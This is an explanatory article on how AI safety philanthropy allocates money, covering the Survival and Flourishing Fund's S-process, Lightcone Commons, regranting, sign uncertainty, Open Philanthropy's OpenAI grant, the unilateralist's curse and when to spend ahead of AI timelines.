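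Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, where a few companies produce most of the profit. Investors find out which companies made money, but an AI safety funder may never learn which grant was the hit, and so may not know whose judgement to trust next time. Karnofsky also cited a few famous philanthropic successes as evidence, though he admitted that the list might have some survivorship bias, since people tend to remember the bets that paid off.

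### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a panel of evaluators but doesn't ask them to agree. It calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises the applications and evaluations while donors provide the money. Its method is the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), describe the main steps. (Mowshowitz writes about AI and has been an evaluator for the fund four times.)

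1. For each applicant, an evaluator enters a curve that shows how much good the next dollar would do. The curve usually falls as the applicant receives more money.
2. The evaluators discuss the applicants and adjust their curves.
3. Each funder enters similar curves for the evaluators, which show how much the funder values letting each one direct more money.
4. The software has the evaluators take turns. At each turn, an evaluator's money goes to the applicant where, by that evaluator's own curve, the next dollar would do the most good.
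5. The funder can make final adjustments.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 and lets one evaluator, Ana, direct $400,000 and another, Ben, direct $200,000. A laboratory, a policy group and a training course have applied. The evaluators score each successive $100,000 as follows.

| Applicant | Ana: 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 | Ben: 1st, 2nd and 3rd $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 10, 8, 5 | 3, 1, 0 |
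| Policy group | 6, 4, 1 | 9, 7, 4 |
| Training course | 7, 3, 1 | 8, 5, 2 |

Ana has twice as much money, so she takes two turns for each of Ben's.

| Turn | Evaluator | Choice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Laboratory, 1st $100,000 | 10 |
| 2 | Ana | Laboratory, 2nd $100,000 | 8 |
| 3 | Ben | Policy group, 1st $100,000 | 9 |
| 4 | Ana | Training course, 1st $100,000 | 7 |
| 5 | Ana | Laboratory, 3rd $100,000 | 5 |
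| 6 | Ben | Policy group, 2nd $100,000 | 7 |

The laboratory receives $300,000, the policy group $200,000 and the course $100,000. The totals would be the same if Ben went first.

Ben scored the course's first $100,000 at 8, but Ana had already funded it by his second turn. He scored the next $100,000 at only 5, so he gave more to the policy group instead. If they had given without seeing each other's choices, both would have funded the course and each applicant would have received $200,000.

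Averaging the scores would also give each applicant $200,000, even if Ana's scores counted twice. The laboratory would lose its third $100,000 because Ben sees no value in it. Under the S-process, an applicant can do well with one strong supporter. The software also never compares Ana's scores with Ben's, so it doesn't matter if one of them uses higher numbers.

The fund's 2025 round had twelve evaluators, six in a main track and three each in tracks for fairness and freedom. Of the $1,014,000 it recommended for PIBBSS, an AI safety research organisation, $1,002,000 came from the freedom track. It also recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, with no support from the main track. A simulated evaluator, which used the average of everyone's curves, accounted for about a tenth of the $34.33 million recommended.

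Some evaluators can have much more influence than others. The six in the main track directed $14.97 million. The three in the freedom track directed almost as much, $13.99 million, although the fund had expected $2–4 million. Those in the fairness track directed only $1.8 million. In the S-process, an evaluator's influence depends on how much the funder trusts them, and here the only funder was Jaan Tallinn.

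The curves are also useful after a round ends. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, the organisers used them to simulate a budget $5 million larger and show other donors where more money could go, which they could not have done with only a list of accepted and rejected applicants.

The method depends on evaluators scoring honestly. An evaluator could give an applicant a low score in the hope that someone else would fund the applicant, leaving more money for the evaluator's other favourites. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system to some extent, but not without making it obvious. He says the fund is unusually good at keeping out those who try.

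### The 2026 main round

When last checked, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed 115 grants from its 2026 main round, totaling $63.13 million. The fund expected to distribute $63.64 million in all, more than double the top of its $14–28 million estimate. Tallinn was the only funder in 2025, and Moskovitz joined him in 2026. They funded 70 of the grants together, and Tallinn funded the other 45 alone.

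The two men often contributed very different amounts. Moskovitz gave $1 million to a group called Dovetail, while Tallinn gave $19,000. Tallinn gave $2.73 million to Oath Technologies, while Moskovitz gave $243,000. Tallinn alone supported METR, which tests what advanced AI systems can do, with $775,000 and a promise to match up to $1.43 million from other donors. One would expect such differences if the funders trusted different evaluators.

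The grants ranged from $4,000 to about $3.7 million and averaged $549,000. PauseAI Global, which campaigns to pause development of the most powerful AI, received about $1.5 million. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which works on ageing, was recommended for nearly $1.4 million. A committee that had to agree on every grant would probably not have chosen both.

Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, reported that the process was under strain. The panel had over 200 applications even after an initial filter, and the fund asked evaluators to spend about 30 hours on the round, or about nine minutes per application if divided equally. In practice, evaluators only have to skim most applications, and at least one evaluator looks more closely at each application. Mowshowitz says he has always spent more than 30 hours on these rounds, sometimes several times as much, and still felt short of time.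 He complained that the rules made evaluators return to every application several times with little benefit.

He also found it hard to express everything he thought about an applicant in a single curve, because one number had to reflect many conflicting considerations. He saw no way to avoid this without making the process even more complicated. But the round had better software, including AI tools, and much better applicants than before, and he would happily have given his choices far more money.

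The Survival and Flourishing Fund's round was also slow. Applications were due on 22 April 2026, and the fund expected to announce its recommendations in September, too late for a small organisation that needs the money to pay salaries in June.

### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, designed a new platform to fix some of these problems. According to *Lightcone Commons* (2026), it keeps the basic S-process, but evaluators don't have to attend meetings or review applications outside their expertise, and they can recommend projects that never applied. Habryka expects them to spend at least 40–50 hours when they start and 20–30 hours in each later round.

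Funders can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both. Habryka suggests that funders who don't already trust an evaluator spend about 10 hours reading and watching the evaluators' debates, and that those who want to choose projects directly allow about 50 hours. Funders who bring their own evaluator could finish in two or three hours.

When several funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder has $10 million and is willing to fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $5 million and would go up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller one about $33,300. The smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. This is fairer than having whoever is most worried that the project will go unfunded pay for all of it.

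Habryka also removed the special treatment of matching pledges, which are promises to give money only if other donors do too. In the 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's algorithm had favoured applicants who accepted part of their money in this form, because the pledge would bring in outside donations. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators decide for themselves whether a pledge makes a grant more cost-effective. A reader of Habryka's post supported the change, arguing that much of the matching money would have been given anyway.

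The platform adds 5% to the cost of each grant an evaluator recommends, with 2% going to the evaluator and 3% to the platform. Applications for the first round closed on 23 August 2026, and Habryka promised recommendations by about 23 October. He expected funders to give $15–25 million in this round. When a reader objected to the wait, he said he hoped to move to monthly rounds in early 2027, which would cut the average time to a decision to two or three weeks.

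### When one person can decide

Some funders save time by letting one person approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does this through speculation grants, which chosen individuals make from their own budgets before the main round ends. Applicants usually enter the main round by receiving one of these grants, although evaluators can admit others. When the fund announced its 2025 results, applicants had already received $6.15 million of the recommended money through speculation grants.

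The full panel's recommendations provide a rough check on the earlier speculation grants. In 2025, seven organisations had received more in these grants than the panel later recommended. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000, but the panel recommended $383,000. Across the seven, the excess came to $0.59 million, about 9% of the early money that went to organisations the panel recommended. This figure leaves out any early grants to applicants the panel rejected. It also measures only disagreement, since the panel may have been wrong.

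Lightcone Commons has a similar system of direct grants. If someone gives a project $10,000 early, the first $10,000 the project wins in the next round goes back into that person's budget. Habryka encourages funders to give larger budgets to people whose early grants the evaluators later rate highly. This rewards people for predicting what the evaluators will like, which may differ from finding projects that work.

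Regranting goes further, because no panel has to approve the grant later. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* shows that by mid-2026, 22 regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,400. Many were much smaller. One regrantor paid $500 for emergency travel to a conference, and a $600 grant helped someone present a poster in Tokyo. Reviewing such requests in the S-process could easily cost more than the grants.

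Some regrantors look for projects. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, asked the research group Forethought to apply and then gave it $200,000. Four other regrantors added $165,000. Joel Becker provided all $150,000 for Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, and said colleagues had strongly influenced his view. Gavin Leech provided $97,000 of the $100,000 that regrantors gave to a feature film about humans gradually losing control to AI.

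Small funders also risk adverse selection, where the projects still looking for money are those that better-informed funders have rejected. Nanda considered this when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for people who write blogs about AI. He thought the project had been overlooked, so its lack of funding wasn't a bad sign. A regrantor who knows the field well can tell whether a project was overlooked or rejected, but one who relies on the application alone probably can't.

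The Long-Term Future Fund has specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects, chosen by a team of fund managers. Bergal's *December 2021* reports that in late 2021 the fund accepted 54% of applications and gave about $2.1 million to 34 grantees, or roughly $61,000 each. Bergal wrote that the fund's public explanations had become shorter because the number of grants was growing and the managers had limited time. The fund was among the first funders to join Lightcone Commons, with about $2 million. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, dates from 2026.

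| Method | Who decides | Time to a decision | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Specialist staff and senior leadership | Three days in one case, six weeks for Resolution | Staff share a mistaken view of the field |
| S-process, 2026 main round | A panel, weighted by the funders | About five months after the deadline | Evaluators have little time for each applicant |
| Speculation grants | One person, before a panel reviews the applicant | Before the round ends | One person is too optimistic |
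| Lightcone Commons | Evaluators, or the funders themselves | About two months after the deadline; faster for direct grants | No evaluator takes an interest in a good project |
| Manifund regranting | One regrantor | Any time, with no fixed rounds | One person is too optimistic or knows too little |
| Long-Term Future Fund | A team of fund managers | No figure | Managers have too little time |

A donor could reasonably use several of these methods. When a project needs $5,000 next week, it makes sense for one informed person to decide quickly, because a mistake would waste little money and a delay could end the project. A $5 million grant justifies more checking. But the size of a grant is a poor guide to how much harm the project could do. Habryka does not let participants in Lightcone Commons block each other's grants, because he wants people who disagree to be able to use the same platform.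 An unusual or dangerous idea therefore needs only one funder who believes in it.

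## Grants that could make the outcome worse

An AI safety project can achieve its aim and still bring a catastrophe closer, so donors in this field often can't tell whether a grant will make the outcome better or worse. They face more of this "sign uncertainty" than most donors.

Safety research can make AI more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, began partly as safety work. It also helped turn language models into chatbots that ordinary people wanted to use.

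Publicity about the danger also tells people how powerful the technology could be, and some of them will want to build it first. According to Forbes India, the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic drew partly on the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to find the best ways to help others. Both labs promised to focus on safety and now compete to build the most capable systems.

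Coefficient Giving warns that a poorly executed campaign might also set back the policy it was meant to promote, since legislators who have rejected a bill may not return to it for years. Even slowing a dangerous technology can do harm. Tuna points out that early accidents led the United States to regulate nuclear power almost out of existence, though more of it might have helped limit climate change.

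### What a doubtful sign does to the calculation

The hypothetical $10 million grant would save an expected 4,100 lives if it were certain to help, but only 820 if it had a 40% chance of doing equal harm. If *p* is the chance that the grant helps, the expected number of lives saved is 4,100 × (2*p* − 1).

| Chance that the grant helps | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,100 | $2,400 |
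| 80% | 2,460 | $4,100 |
| 72% | 1,800 | $5,500, the same as bed nets |
| 60% | 820 | $12,200 |
| 50% | 0 | No lives saved |
| 40% | −820 | Lives lost |

A donor who counts only present people would therefore have to be at least 72% confident that the grant helps before preferring it to bed nets. If the possible harm were twice the possible benefit, a 60% chance of helping would no longer justify the grant, because the expected result would be a net loss of 820 lives.

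Counting future people makes the case for a grant much less sensitive to errors about the size of its effect, but just as sensitive to errors about whether it helps or harms. Suppose 10¹⁴ future lives are at stake and a grant will either save or lose 50 million of them in expectation. If it has a 60% chance of helping, it saves an expected 10 million lives, but if the chance is 40%, it loses 10 million.

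Learning whether a grant would help or do harm can be worth more than the grant itself. Suppose a donor thinks her grant has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing harm. If she could learn which before paying, she would make the grant only if it helped, and the expected number of lives saved would rise from 820 to 2,460. No study could settle the question completely, but even partial answers could be valuable.

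### Arguments that keep reversing the conclusion

In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) compared a donor to a hiker with a map and a compass. The hiker makes small corrections to her course, then notices that the compass magnet has come loose, which makes her corrections worthless. A crucial consideration is an argument or fact that, like the loose magnet, calls for a major change of direction.

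Bostrom uses the term "deliberation ladder" for several crucial considerations about the same goal that can point in opposite directions. His main technological example was nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He took parts of the example from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*. Bostrom's slides replace nanotechnology with an unnamed "X-Tech", because the same arguments could apply to other technologies. Should a donor favour more funding for X-Tech?

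1. Yes, because it could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy.
2. No, because it could lead to new weapons of mass destruction that threaten humanity's survival.
3. Yes, because someone will develop it anyway, and the risks will be greater if responsible people leave it to irresponsible ones.
4. No, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money would only leave them less time to prepare for the dangers.
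5. Yes, because nobody will prepare seriously until a massive project is under way. A project that starts early has further to go and takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare.
6. No, because superintelligence or widespread surveillance might control the dangers of X-Tech, but X-Tech would not reduce theirs. It would be better for X-Tech to come later.
7. Don't oppose the funding, because opposition would antagonise scientists. A small group can achieve more by working with them on safeguards than by trying to change a national budget.

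Bostrom saw no reason to think the series of considerations ended there. Each one is plausible, so a donor's decision may depend mostly on when she stops looking for more.

He suggested that ladders are less common in private life because billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results. Nobody has comparable experience of steering a civilisation, so even a trivial improvement is hard to judge. For example, if a secretary in Oxford's computer science department sets up a mailing list that saves everyone time, the main effect might be to bring dangerous AI slightly closer.

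As a partial remedy, Bostrom proposed looking for "signposts", broad changes that a donor can judge to be good or bad with some confidence, even before knowing how to bring them about. He tentatively favoured slower progress in AI and computer hardware, and faster progress on controlling AI. He also wanted the leading AI project to be years ahead of its rivals, so that it could slow down near the end and add safeguards. He couldn't tell whether faster economic growth would be good. He was even unsure about preventing smaller catastrophes, since a small disaster might prompt people to prepare for a larger one.

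For people who have to act in the meantime, Bostrom had no "crisp answer" but some advice:

- Avoid hasty steps, especially irreversible ones.
- Pay for more analysis.
- When a striking new argument appears, change your estimates by less than it seems to demand, because another may soon follow.
- Give several moral theories a say, as if each had delegates in a parliament.
- Put more weight on nearer and more manageable goals while the larger question remains unsettled.
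- Help civilisation become wiser about using its powers before giving it more of them.

This advice is harder to follow for a donor who expects transformative AI within a few years, because waiting for more analysis may itself be an irreversible choice.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

Bostrom's signposts conflict when a donor considers funding a leading AI laboratory that says it cares about safety. The money may speed up AI development, but it may also make the laboratory more careful. Open Philanthropy faced this choice with OpenAI in 2017, when the laboratory was still a nonprofit and less than two years old.

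Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) announced a grant of $30 million, paid over three years. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research and the study of future policy problems.

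Open Philanthropy thought that general support for OpenAI would probably be beneficial, but the case for the grant depended on its partnership with OpenAI. It considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations outside academia and government that best combined top researchers, advanced work and an explicit aim of building transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, and expected a close relationship with OpenAI to prepare it for many situations, which no single line of research could do.

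In its published reasons for the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the money might speed up dangerous AI, though it said that explaining all its thinking would be too difficult. It did mention an earlier disagreement with OpenAI, which had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that keeping some breakthroughs secure might be safer.

Some people objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum wasn't meaningful to OpenAI, what OpenAI gained must be the endorsement of a respected safety funder.

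When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI named Karnofsky among the few remaining directors. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 intensified the race among technology companies. A year later the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, but he returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left. After OpenAI restructured in 2025, the nonprofit had a 26% stake worth about $130 billion, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*. It also kept formal power over safety decisions through a committee.

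Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force, since he guessed that a company in its place would have cared less about the risks. He also thought that taking part in OpenAI's early decisions had brought benefits.

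Later that year, people on an online forum debated the grant in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs…*. One supporter thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, because $30 million was a low price for influence over OpenAI. A critic replied that the grant could have done more harm than good if it had sped up the race by even 0.001%. The opposing argument was that a 5% greater focus on alignment would be well worth a speed-up of that size. Nobody could measure either effect, but the critic thought a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh such a gain, while admitting that a decent counterargument could change his mind.

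The supporter worried less about the money than about the people who went to work at OpenAI. He guessed that employees motivated by AI risk had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, though he did not think the grant was the reason most of them joined. Hoffman's point about endorsement therefore matters more than the size of the grant.

The verdict on a grant can also change quickly. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on alignment research over four years, and one commenter in the discussion concluded that the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the computing power used to train AI was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 0.06% of the 2027 amount. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work.

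### A bad result or a bad decision

Even if OpenAI has made the world more dangerous, the grant may have been a reasonable decision. A donor who makes ten grants, each with a 60% chance of helping, should expect about four to do harm. A reckless grant can also turn out well, so the fair way to judge a decision is by what the donor knew, or could have found out, at the time.

Open Philanthropy correctly forecast that OpenAI would become extraordinarily important. That importance increased both the good and the harm the grant could do, but in its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy said much less about which was more likely. Three years earlier, Bostrom had argued publicly that AI should probably arrive more slowly. A careful donor could have considered this argument and still made the grant, because OpenAI had other sources of money and $30 million may have done little to speed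 it up. Leaving out the danger of speeding up AI was a flaw in the published reasoning, however the grant turned out.

The result is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done without the grant. Open Philanthropy planned to review the grant informally each year, and in more depth at the end of the three years, before considering renewal. One of its main questions was whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. Evidence on that question would be a better guide to the grant's effect than OpenAI's later fame or the failed dismissal of Altman.

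### When the most optimistic funder decides

Other funders had no say in the OpenAI grant, although its effects could reach everyone. Such situations create a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the "unilateralist's curse". If several well-meaning people can each take an action alone, the one who acts will usually be the one with the most optimistic estimate of the benefits. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that at least one will overestimate the benefits badly enough to do something harmful.

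Suppose a harmful project has a true value of −1 and a good one has a true value of +1. Each funder estimates a project's value with a normally distributed error (standard deviation 1) and approves the project if the estimate is above zero. The table shows how often each project goes ahead if the funders' errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful project goes ahead | Good project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
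| There is only one funder | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five funders can pay | 58% | Almost 100% |
| A majority of the five must approve | 3% | 97% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 42% |

Even if each funder wrongly approves only 16% of harmful projects, five funders deciding independently will together fund most of the harmful projects they all review. With thirteen funders, the number in Manifund's table of AI safety funders, the chance that at least one approves a given harmful project rises to 89%. The same problem can occur within a single fund, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives around 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000–500,000 each for speculation grants. The real odds are lower than these figures, because funders don't all look at every project and often share the same information and opinions.

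Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people in this position lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. They could share their evidence, take a vote, or hold back when they know others have considered the same action and decided against it.

### Checks and what they cost

A funder's simplest check is to imagine the worst plausible result before making a grant. Coefficient Giving looks for projects whose worst case is acceptable, but it says nearly all ambitious grants have some chance of a negative outcome, so it can't reject every project that might do harm. Karnofsky told Patel that Open Philanthropy was somewhat conservative about possible harms and investigated them until further work was no longer worth the effort. If the benefits still seemed larger, it generally went ahead. This check takes little effort, but staff can use it only against dangers they can imagine,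 so it would not have helped Bostrom's hiker, who had no reason to suspect her compass.

Other funders may see dangers that a funder has missed, which is a reason to consult them. Consultation takes time, however, and works poorly if everyone consulted trusts the same few experts. A funder may also take another's refusal to support a project as a warning when the other funder lacked the time or the budget.

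In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp, which helps carry out the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, tried a more formal version. Its *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes a panel of nine outside organisations, four of which agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. The company asked the panel to review 30–35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Each organisation could give a positive or negative opinion on a grant, or abstain. The company usually told the fund's evaluators how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its own staff and the funders could see which organisation gave which opinion.

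The opinions weren't binding. The company made the final choice, and it can decline to facilitate a grant. Early messages to evaluators had wrongly presented the panel as able to approve or veto grants, and the chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility for the mistake. In an update that Manifund quotes, he also acknowledged that the round's process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The company did not facilitate some of the grants the evaluators had recommended.

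The panel's members know the field well, but the company chose them from organisations it had worked with or recommended for funding. Some may compete with the applicants they review. Confidentiality lets them speak freely, but it makes it harder for an applicant to answer a mistaken objection. A check made after payment can't recover the money. In October 2026, the fund withdrew a recommendation because of the recipient's public statements, but it had already paid him a speculation grant.

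Too much caution would also block good grants. Coefficient Giving argues that consensus filters out unusual ideas, and it counts some of those ideas among its greatest successes. The model partly supports this, since requiring all five funders to approve stops 58% of the good projects. If good and harmful projects are equally common and equally large in their effects, giving every funder a veto does exactly as badly as letting any one of them fund a project, and a majority vote does much better than either.

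Giving every funder a veto would be better than a majority vote only if harmful projects did about 18 times as much harm as good projects did good, assuming the same chances of error. Few training courses or small research projects could do that much harm, but a project could if it published a dangerous method, which can't be taken back, or set off a race between governments.

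## When to spend the money

A donor who has found a good project can fund it now or invest the money and give more later. For most causes, the choice depends on whether the investment will grow faster than the cost of doing good. A donor who expects transformative AI also has to consider whether a later gift would come too late to matter.

### The case for patience

The economist Philip Trammell developed the best-known argument for waiting, called patient philanthropy. Most people, governments and donors would rather have a benefit today than an equal benefit in thirty years. Their impatience raises the return investors can earn by waiting. A donor who cares equally about people in every year can earn that return without giving up anything she values.

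Suppose a donor invests $1 million at 5% a year after inflation. In a century, it will have grown to about $131 million. The world will probably be richer by then, and cheap ways to help people will probably be harder to find. But even if the cost of doing the same amount of good rises by 2% a year, the money will do about 18 times as much good as it would today.

The fund might not last that long, since a government could seize it or later trustees could abandon its purpose. If the chance of losing everything is 2% a year, the expected advantage of waiting falls from 18 times to 2.4 times.

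Trammell also studied what happens when patient and impatient donors support the same cause. In the simplest versions of his model, the impatient donors pay for the early work and the patient donors spend nothing until later. Waiting is therefore most attractive in a cause that already has many impatient donors.

### What a deadline does

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that money for AI safety stops mattering, either because the outcome has been settled or because AI has made the donor's fortune trivial. At a 5% real return, a dollar invested for a year is worth as much as $0.945 spent now (1.05 × 0.90). At a 30% return, it is worth $1.17. The donor breaks even at a return of about 11%.

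| Yearly chance that money stops mattering | Return needed to justify waiting | Value of $1 kept for five years at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | $1.15 |
| 5% | 5.3% | $0.99 |
| 10% | 11.1% | $0.75 |
| 20% | 25.0% | $0.42 |

If there is a 10% chance each year that money stops mattering, the chance that it still matters after a century is about one in 38,000, so the patient donor's $131 million would almost certainly be useless.

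The sum gives the value of one more dollar. A field can use only so much money in a year, so that value doesn't by itself justify spending everything at once. Economists often model this limit by assuming that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same benefit. Under that assumption, the best plan is to spend a share of the fund each year equal to the yearly chance that money stops mattering, whatever return the fund earns.

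With $100 million and a 10% chance, the donor would spend $10 million in the first year. Her investment return would affect only later spending, which would shrink by 5.5% a year at a 5% return and grow by 17% a year at a 30% return. A donor who put the chance at 0.5% would spend only $500,000 in the first year, which is close to what patient philanthropists recommend.

### What the sum leaves out

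Early grants can also earn a return, because a researcher who joins the field today can train others. If each new researcher trained one more every four years, their number would grow by about 19% a year, faster than most investments. The real return is lower, since some of those people would have joined anyway and all of them need salaries. But a donor deciding whether to give now or invest the money will undervalue the grant if she counts only its immediate effect.

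Learning is a reason to wait. At a 5% return and a 10% yearly chance that money stops mattering, a year's delay costs 5.5% of the money's expected value, so waiting is worthwhile if what the donor learns makes her grants about 6% better. That is a small improvement in a field where donors are often unsure whether a grant helps or harms. However, donors learn a good deal by making grants, so one who funds nothing while she waits may learn little.

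The donor also has to guess what others will give, since an extra dollar does less good in a field that has more funding. If the field's budget tripled within the year, a dollar kept for that year would do about as much good as 32 cents spent now, instead of 94.5 cents.

### Planning for an uncertain date

Michael Dickens put much of his pay from a technology startup into a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. He now earns little, so the fund may hold most of what he will ever give. He built a model to decide how much to donate each year. Its main input is a probability distribution for the date of the singularity, after which he assumes money will no longer matter.

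Dickens wasn't sure whether early or late donations do more good, so he would give equal amounts every year if he knew the date. With five years left, he would give 20% of the starting sum each year, and with ten years left, 10%. If the two dates are equally likely, his rule averages the plans:

1. In each of the first five years he gives half of 20% plus half of 10%, or 15%.
2. If the singularity hasn't come by then, he gives half of 10%, or 5%, in each of the next five years.

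After five years the donor has given away 75% of the money. If the singularity comes then, the remaining quarter is wasted. If it comes five years later, he has spent faster than he would have liked, but he still has money left to give.

He then replaced the two dates with continuous distributions that had a median of seven years, one log-normal and the other a Pareto distribution that excluded the first three years. Under both, the best schedule was to give around 20% of the starting sum in the first year and less each year after that, though giving fell faster under the Pareto distribution. He recommends running the model again before each donation, because every year without a singularity changes the odds.

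Averaging the plans is a rule of thumb. If each doubling of a year's spending is equally valuable and unspent money earns nothing, a donor facing the same two dates should give 13.3% a year for five years and then 6.7%. Under Dickens's rule, the donor would give somewhat faster.

One reader objected that the model ignores investment returns. He expected funds that bet on AI to return 50–100% a year, as some had done recently. He also estimated that AI, robotics and computer chips make up about 3% of the world's capital and could become most of it, which would multiply an investment in them about thirtyfold in a decade. Dickens had assumed a 5% real return, too small to change his results much. Dickens replied that other investors can see the same record and have presumably priced it in, and that stocks that do very well for three to five years have tended to lag the market afterwards.

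The reader's numbers are hard to reconcile. Growing thirtyfold in ten years takes a return of about 40% a year. At 50% a year, an industry with 3% of the world's capital would be worth more than all of today's capital within a decade, and at 100% it would be worth about thirty times as much. Such returns are possible only if AI makes the whole economy vastly larger, and by then the donor's money may no longer matter.

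Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, gave a different reason for haste in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). Extra work will add less if AI comes late, because many more people will have worked on its risks by then, and there will be no later chance to do the work if AI comes soon. He concluded that, other things being equal, donors should prefer to act early and to prepare for AI to come soon, even if they think that unlikely.

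Suppose there is a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives in three years, when the field will have spent $5 billion in total, and an 80% chance that it arrives in 15 years, when the total will be $50 billion. If each doubling of the total is equally valuable, the next dollar's value is the probability divided by the total:

- Early arrival: 0.20 ÷ 5 = 0.040
- Late arrival: 0.80 ÷ 50 = 0.016

Preparing for the early date is worth 2.5 times as much as preparing for the late one, although the late date is four times as likely. A grant today that helps in both cases scores 0.056, while money saved for the late case scores 0.016 multiplied by its growth. The savings would have to grow by 8.7% a year for 15 years to match the grant. This assumes that what the grant funds will still be useful in 15 years, which is probably true of an institution that keeps hiring good people but might not be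 true of a study of how current models behave.

### The expected wave of AI money

Both arguments are stronger if other donors are about to become much richer. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, cites a widely read estimate from May 2026 by Nan Ransohoff, who heads public goods at the payments company Stripe. She assumed that donors would spend 10% of about $370 billion in AI wealth intended for philanthropy, or $37 billion, each year. At 5%, roughly the legal minimum for American private foundations, they would spend $18.5 billion a year.

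Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving made a similar forecast of roughly $40 billion a year, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, notes that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares.

Both estimates cover every cause. If 5% of Berger's $40 billion went to AI safety, that would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than Manifund's estimate for the whole field in 2026.

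Anthropic's founders and staff account for much of the expected money. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October 2026 the company added a pledge of 5% of its own shares to a new Public Benefit Fund. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai, 2026) valued that pledge at $48 billion, based on investors' $965 billion valuation of Anthropic in May. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) valued it at $100 billion if the company reached $2 trillion.

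The fund may pay for little AI safety work. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep much of its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. Anthropic named work on AI's effects on jobs as one potential use. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so it can give money directly to groups of people as well as to nonprofits.

### What the listing has released

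Anthropic sold its first public shares on 18 November 2026 at $83 each, and trading began the next day. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, counted 846.8 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund. She also cited TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock. Anthropic matches each share given by longer-serving staff with three more, and each share given by newer staff with one more. TechCrunch put the matching shares at roughly $53 billion. The fund, the pledges and the matching shares together came to about $156 billion at $95 a share.

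The table applies these share counts to three prices.

| Share price | Public Benefit Fund | Fund, employee pledges and matches | Founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83, the offer price | $70 billion | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $73.85, the low on 25 November | $63 billion | $121 billion | $100 billion |
| $121.04, the close on 3 December | $102 billion | $199 billion | $163 billion |

Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund each time its value rises by 50%. According to TechCrunch, that first happens at $124.50 a share. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German market report, says the price briefly passed that level in overnight trading on 3–4 December, then fell back to about $117.

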